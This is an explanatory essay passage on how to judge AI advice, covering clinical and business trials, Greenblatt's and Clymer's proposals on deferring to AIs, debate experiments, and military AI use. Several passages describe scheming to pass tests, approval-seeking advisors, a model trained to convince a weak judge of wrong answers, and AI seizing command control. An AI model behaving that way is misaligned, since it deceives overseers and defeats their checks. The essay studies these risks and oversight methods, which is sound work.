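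Users can filter out bad advice more easily when the task is narrow. The financial chatbot had a list of ten known mistakes and expert arguments against each, and its users only had to accept or reject one point. A business mentor can suggest almost anything, and each suggestion may help one shop and harm another. The Penda tool is between the two, since a missing temperature reading is easy to spot but a wrong diagnosis may not be.

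People also use advice better when they soon find out whether it was good. A clinician who corrects a prescription sees the alert change colour within seconds, although this shows only that the prescription now passes the tool's checks, not that the patient will recover. A shop owner who cuts her prices has to wait for the month's accounts, which the weather and a rival's sale may also have affected.

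These explanations fit the trials but remain tentative. The trials took place in different countries with different models and outcomes, and none varied the filter, the task and the speed of feedback separately.

### What happens to skill

Advice can improve a person's immediate results but leave them less able to manage without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four clinics in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors then did some examinations with it and some without.

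Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may miss more. The patients in the second period may also have been healthier. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had without it in the first. A change in patients or workload would easily explain this, but so would a loss of skill that the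 AI only partly made up for.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less watchful because they were used to waiting for the marker. That would be just as bad for the patients, but probably easier to reverse. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have them all work without it.

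In the first Penda study, by contrast, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts. This suggests that they had learned to avoid the mistakes, though part of the drop may have come from learning to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts. They never had to work without the tool afterwards, so the study can't show what they would have retained.

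The two tools also help at different times. The colonoscopy system marks the spot while the doctor is still looking, whereas Penda's tool comments after the clinician has written something down. It seems plausible that people keep more of a skill when they have to try first, although these two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. If the baker drafts her own cash-flow forecast before asking the advisor to find errors, she at least gets practice at forecasting.

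### A record of decisions

The baker can keep a record of her decisions, though she can't run a trial with thousands of people. For each decision, she writes down her own estimate, the advice and its stated odds, what she decided, and what happened. She also needs to make some decisions without the advisor so that she has something to compare the others with. The entries below are invented.

| Question, with a date for checking | Her estimate | Advice and odds | Decision | Outcome |
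|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the new butter supplier deliver on time every week in May? | 70% | Switch, 85% | Switched | Yes |
| Will the Easter stall take more than 900? | 50% | Don't book it, 35% | Booked it | No, it took 640 |
| Will a summer helper stay until September? | 60% | Saved unread: don't hire, 40% | Hired one | Yes |

She should fill in the first four columns before she knows the result, and word the question so that nobody can dispute the answer. Writing her own estimate before seeing the advice follows the Nigerian design, in which each patient had one plan made before the advice and one made after. Once she has enough entries, she can score both sets of odds and look separately at the advice she followed and the advice she rejected.

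The third entry is based on an idea from Penda, which ran its tool in a "shadow mode" for clinicians without access. The software recorded the alerts it would have given but didn't display them. The baker can have someone else put the question to the advisor and keep the answer from her until the helper has left or stayed. She then learns what the advisor said about a decision it could not influence.

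For small decisions that come up often, she can run an experiment. Every Monday she tosses a coin to decide whether she or the advisor sets the number of loaves to bake that week. She then adds up the cost of unsold bread and missed sales. Suppose this cost averages 110 in the advisor's weeks and 130 in hers, with a standard deviation of 40 from week to week. After 26 weeks of each, the advisor's average saving is 20 a week, with a 95% range from a loss of about 2 to a saving of about 42, so the saving could still be luck. With 52 weeks of each, the same average saving would have a range of about 5 to 35.

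She has to count each week according to what the coin assigned, even if she overruled the advisor midweek. Otherwise she may leave out the weeks when its advice looked foolish and overestimate its results. The two Penda studies likewise grouped patients by whether their clinician had been assigned the tool, even if the clinician ignored its advice. A company with 40 shops could get an answer much sooner by giving the advisor to 20 of them, chosen at random.

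She can't judge the advisor's advice on leases from its advice on loaves, and she shouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to take advice on a lease. But the weeks without the advisor can also help her check whether her own judgment is getting worse. If those weeks cost her 130 on average in the first year and 150 in the second, while flour prices and trade have stayed much the same, she may be getting worse at estimating how much bread people will buy.

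## Judging advice that cannot be checked in time

A baker can test an AI advisor on a year's worth of loaves, and pilots can obey a collision-avoidance advisory because the same narrow problem comes up again and again. Wars differ too much from one another for advice about them to be tested this way. A government that asks whether a rival will back down in a border crisis gets one answer and one outcome, and it sees the outcome only after it has moved its troops. Some decisions about AI are similar, such as whether to let AI systems design their own successors.

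One outcome is weak evidence about an advisor. Suppose a good advisor's strategies succeed 90% of the time and a poor one's 60%, and a government thinks its advisor is equally likely to be either. (These figures are invented, like the others in this section that have no source.) If the strategy succeeds, the chance that the advisor is good rises only from 50% to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If it fails, the chance falls to 20%. That result is more informative, but it comes too late to help. Goldhaber hopes that shared advisors could help rivals cooperate, but the same difficulty applies there. Anyone who follows such advice has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the advisor answers questions that people can check.

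### Handing over the strategy

Ryan Greenblatt discusses the largest version of this problem in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay. By "deferring" he means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building better successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Humans would keep the choices that depend on long-run values, such as how the world should be governed, and could still correct the systems or shut them down. This goes well beyond taking advice, because the AIs would also carry out the strategy. But people could defer by degrees, for instance by handing over technical research and keeping strategy for themselves until later systems are better at it.

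Greenblatt expects people to defer to AI on more and more decisions because doing everything themselves will make them too slow to compete. He worries most about decisions with poor feedback. Companies have a much stronger commercial reason to fix faults that show up quickly, such as code that doesn't run, than to fix bad judgement on a question like "How should we manage the risks from AI?", where a mistake may stay hidden for years. An AI could therefore be excellent at software and poor at strategy. He wants systems that form sound beliefs even where they seldom get feedback, and that make a real effort on work nobody can check. Matching top human experts seems to him a reasonable target, though he admits that nobody really knows what level is enough.

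One objection is that experts disagree about AI risk, so nobody knows what sound judgement would look like. Greenblatt replies that human researchers doing the same work would face the same disagreement. He thinks judgement that is weaker, but still within the range of thoughtful experts, might make the work several times slower without ruining it. His reply shows that AIs may be no worse than people here, but it doesn't show that either would be good enough.

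He doesn't require the first systems to be perfect, because he hopes they will improve the judgement and reliability of the next ones. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose, for illustration, that a system that makes serious strategic errors at the rate *e* builds a successor with an error rate of 10 × *e*². The rate then shrinks with each generation if it starts below 10% and grows if it starts above.

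| Starting error rate | Next generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.4% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 12% | 14.4% | 20.7% | 43% |

On a test of 100 questions, these two systems would get about 8 and 12 wrong, a difference that could easily be luck. So even if the basin exists, people may be unable to tell whether they have started inside it. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like it exists, but says the details are unclear. He tentatively estimates that, given a good start, the AIs would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even if they were only about a month ahead of outside dangers.

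It also depends on his explicit assumption that somebody has separately dealt with *scheming*, in which an AI deliberately hides its aims and behaves well to pass tests, and with other problems that would make tests misleading. He considers scheming a large part of the difficulty. Without this assumption, a good test result could mean either that the system has sound judgement or that it recognised the test.

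Greenblatt thinks that deferring may be the best option left to people who have run out of time, but he says that doing so in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better. How much better depends on the dangers of waiting. Suppose deferring today has a 30% chance of ending in disaster, and a year of testing would cut this to 10%. If the year itself brings a 15% chance of disaster from another source, such as a rival's AI, the total risk of waiting is

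1 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 23.5%.

Waiting is still safer unless the danger during the year reaches about 22%. People in a race may overestimate that danger because they can see their rival moving but cannot yet see the flaws that another year of testing would find.

### From questions with answers to questions without

Josh Clymer made a related proposal about a year earlier in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*. He was responding to a worry he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people train an AI on their own judgements of a subject they don't understand, it may learn to repeat their mistakes more convincingly.

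Clymer proposes grading how an AI investigates a question rather than whether its conclusion matches the grader's. Developers would reward it for revising its conclusions in response to evidence and for identifying the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which graders have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. They would also train several AIs under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament of advisors". For an important decision, the parliament would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give a combined answer. Clymer's standard is that this answer should be better than the one people would have reached alone, so the advisors could keep some human biases and still be worth following.

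Developers could check the method by withholding all information from after 2020, then seeing whether the AIs forecast later events better than people and rediscover the main results in several fields. This would test the AIs' judgement on questions whose answers are now known but were withheld from them.

The proposal depends on good habits carrying over from questions that people can grade to questions they can't. CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on national security, describes a simple case where training did not carry over (2026). An AI was trained to reach a coin in a series of obstacle courses. The coin was always at the far right, and the AI succeeded every time. When the coin was somewhere else, the AI ignored it and went to the right edge. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, and no score from the original courses could have revealed the difference.

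For an advisor, the equivalent of "go right" would be "write what a careful grader finds convincing". On questions that graders can check, this often gives the same answers as "find the truth". Clymer accepts that an AI might be very sycophantic by default, and that his method fails if the AI is seriously misaligned, for example if it pursues approval above all else. One commenter objected that critics are worried about work that is subtly wrong and hard to tell from good work. Clymer replied that AIs would learn to find such mistakes to the extent that human graders could, which leaves the problem unsolved for mistakes that no grader can see.

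Developers can test whether an AI's good behaviour extends beyond the conditions it was trained under by making some checks much more thorough than those used in training. For example, if graders spend one hour on each answer during training, developers could later pay for longer checks. Greenblatt suggests varying the quality of human oversight and the length of tasks to see how well behaviour holds up beyond what people supervised.

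| Time people need to check an answer | Advisor that looks for the truth: share right | Advisor that looks for approval: share right |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 90% | 90% |
| One day | 89% | 82% |
| One month | 87% | 68% |

The one-hour results are identical, but the longer checks separate the two advisors. Forty month-long checks would take one person more than three years, and would still leave a margin of about 14 points either way around the 68%. A national strategy might take ten years to judge, so developers would have to extrapolate far beyond the last row. A steep fall would be a good reason to reject an advisor, while a flat trend would be encouraging but wouldn't rule out a different failure on longer tasks.

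Greenblatt also suggests testing AIs on research that organisations never published, because an AI can't have read the answers. He expects good tests to need a lot of human judgement, which AI can't easily speed up. He thinks designing them would go badly if people had only a few months.

### Two advisors arguing before a judge

People can have another AI attack an advisor's advice instead of testing the advisor beforehand. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, *debate*, in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or another AI, picks one. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending it. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, as an ordinary advisor does.

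*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes mixed results from experiments in 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains when the judge could see all the material, so some of the benefit in Khan's design came from learning what was in the text rather than from judging the arguments better. The paper also cites 2025 work by Engels and others, who compared four ways of supervising a stronger AI in games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but every method failed more often as the stronger AI improved.

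The newest evidence about human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In one group, participants picked one of two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. About half started with a false belief about the subject in general. In another group, participants questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one of the statements.

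| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved people's answers and consultancy did not. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve, and its final score of 57.6% was not far above guessing. With around 100 people in each group, the nine-point difference between their final scores could also be due to chance. Participants' confidence was informative, since those who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time.

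AI judges did less well. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation based on programming tasks and logic puzzles. They tested five pairs of models, with the stronger model in each pair as debater and the weaker one as judge. A critic could agree or disagree with a proposed answer. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, because criticism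 is of little use to a judge that doesn't check it. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, so a decision-maker may gain little from further rounds of argument.

Debate may also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve maths problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as its only reward. Without a critic, the model learned to convince this judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

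The critic could mislead the judge too. With no word limit, it won almost every time because the judge favoured long criticisms, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They could detect this bias because the maths problems had known answers. In a debate about whether a rival will back down, nobody could tell whether the critic had won because it was right or because it wrote more.

Debate is most useful when it leads to something the judge can check. If one side argues that a plan assumes a bridge can carry tanks, a minister can ask an engineer about it that afternoon. The claim that the rival's leader is too proud to retreat would not help her in the same way, because she can't check it.

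### Target lists and war games

The best-documented government uses of AI advice are military. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. General use has also spread quickly, with the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service reaching 1.5 million users in six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). That figure does not measure how many users asked for advice about strategy.

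IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from a policy institute, defines these systems as tools that process large amounts of data to make recommendations to military decision-makers. It warns that they can contribute to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human formally makes the decision. Speed is part of the reason. Twenty officers dividing 1,000 targets equally and working 12 hours each would have about 14 minutes per target. That may be enough time to compare a photograph with a map, but not to find out who is inside a building.

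The Pentagon's testing of AI models has not kept pace with its adoption of them. Kane and Chaudhry note that a January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt the newest models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to discover how each one fails. Defense One (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried that users might come to depend on a single untrustworthy tool. An official at Anthropic was concerned that the company had not validated its model for compiling lists of targets. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic about limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon went from allowing one company to supply models to its most secret networks to allowing eight. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in its capacity to evaluate those models.

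People can often establish within days whether a targeting decision led to a strike on a warehouse or a school, but they may dispute for decades whether the campaign's strategy was wise.

Researchers can study such decisions in simulated crises, but these provide limited evidence about advice. A news summary from the Improve the News Foundation describes simulations in which AI models used nuclear weapons, and mentions studies in which models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as routine. When models choose the moves themselves, they act as agents rather than advisors, and a leader might have rejected the same move if a model had only recommended it. There have also been too few real nuclear crises to check the simulations against. A more useful experiment would randomly assign experienced officials to play with or without an AI advisor. It could show whether the advisor made them escalate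 more often, but not whether escalating was a mistake.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders won't hand nuclear decisions to AI, because doing so would end a leader's career in a democracy and authoritarian leaders dislike giving power to anyone. This is plausible for launch authority but less reassuring about advice, since a leader who keeps the final decision can still base it on an AI's account of what is happening.

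A nuclear crisis can allow more time for a decision than people usually assume. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that a leader might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, but days or weeks in other situations. A leader with two weeks can have other people check the facts behind the advice, and a rule written for the worst case would needlessly give up that chance.

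### Why ten copies are not ten opinions

A leader who can't wait for the outcome may ask more advisors instead. This helps most when the advisors' mistakes are independent.

Suppose ten advisors all say that the rival will back down. Each is right 70% of the time on questions like this, and the leader had thought the chances were even. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If they are copies that always give the same answer, the odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, the same as with one advisor.

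Real copies don't always agree, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. But they can share a blind spot, such as a false belief about the rival that was common in their training text. Suppose 20% of questions fall into the blind spot, where every copy is wrong, and each copy is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, independently of the others. One copy is then right 0.8 × 87.5% = 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of ten is right about 80% of the time, and no number of copies can raise this further. When all ten copies agree, they are right with probability

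(0.8 × 0.875¹⁰) ÷ (0.8 × 0.875¹⁰ + 0.2) ≈ 51%.

At least one copy usually gives a different answer on ordinary questions, but the copies always agree on questions in the blind spot. In this example, a unanimous answer is therefore less reliable than a single copy's answer.

The same limit applies when advisors give estimates. If each has a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between any two advisors' errors is *ρ* (0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical), the typical error of the average of *n* estimates is

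*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*).

The table shows the result when each advisor's estimate of the chance that the rival backs down is typically off by 20 percentage points.

| Advisors | Correlation of errors | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 20 points |
| Ten independent advisors | 0 | 6.3 points |
| Ten copies of one model | 0.6 | 16 points |
| A thousand copies of one model | 0.6 | 15.5 points |
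| Three advisors with different training and sources | 0.1 | 12.6 points |

Three different advisors do better than a thousand copies of one advisor. The formula also shows a weakness in Clymer's parliament, because advisors trained under only "slightly different conditions" may make very similar mistakes. How differently its members were trained therefore matters more than how many there are.

Carro and colleagues found that enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When seven judges running on a mix of models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In three-judge panels of copies, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one who alone had a wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The researchers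 had told some judges to hold false beliefs, and the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using different models. It does suggest collecting each advisor's answer before letting any of them read the others'.

Buying from eight companies instead of one should help for the same reason, but their models may have been trained on much of the same text. A government can measure the overlap by giving all eight models the same few hundred questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. A human specialist who has lived in the rival country may add more than a ninth model.

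### A single point of failure

Shared errors become more dangerous when they reach every level of an organisation. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns of "algorithmic monoculture" in military command, in which shared models remove the variety of thinking that lets people notice what the models miss.

Torges (2026) makes a related argument in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for Forethought. Armies depend on obedience, but officers have a little room to question or delay an order, or to refuse one that is plainly unlawful. This stops one bad order from spreading through the whole force. As machines that always obey replace these officers, control may become concentrated in a few people or systems at the top. A hacker, a plotter inside the government or a faulty AI could then take control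 of much of the force by compromising only those few.

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov discounted an alert from a missile-warning system that he knew to be new and untested, and didn't report it up the chain of command, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He had no record of past attacks to consult, but doubt was still reasonable. If the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and the system detected 99% of attacks but also gave a false alarm on 1% of quiet nights, the chance of a real attack after an alert would have been only about 1%.

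Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. The first checks that orders are genuine, for example cryptographically. The second limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and avoids a weakness shared by all the systems. The third checks whether the orders themselves are sound, by requiring a second party's consent or allowing refusal on narrow grounds such as illegality.

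His main concern is machines that carry out orders, but AI advice can weaken the last safeguard even if humans hold every post. Suppose two officials must both approve an attack, and each would approve a disastrous one 10% of the time. If they judge independently, both will approve it 1% of the time. If both follow the same model's advice, and the model makes that mistake 10% of the time, both will approve it 10% of the time.

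Torges expects commanders to welcome safeguards that protect their control but often to resist checks on their own orders, and those checks usually need their agreement. A head of government is more likely to accept a second official with a different model and separate advisers if this is arranged before a crisis, when she doesn't yet know which of them will disagree with her.
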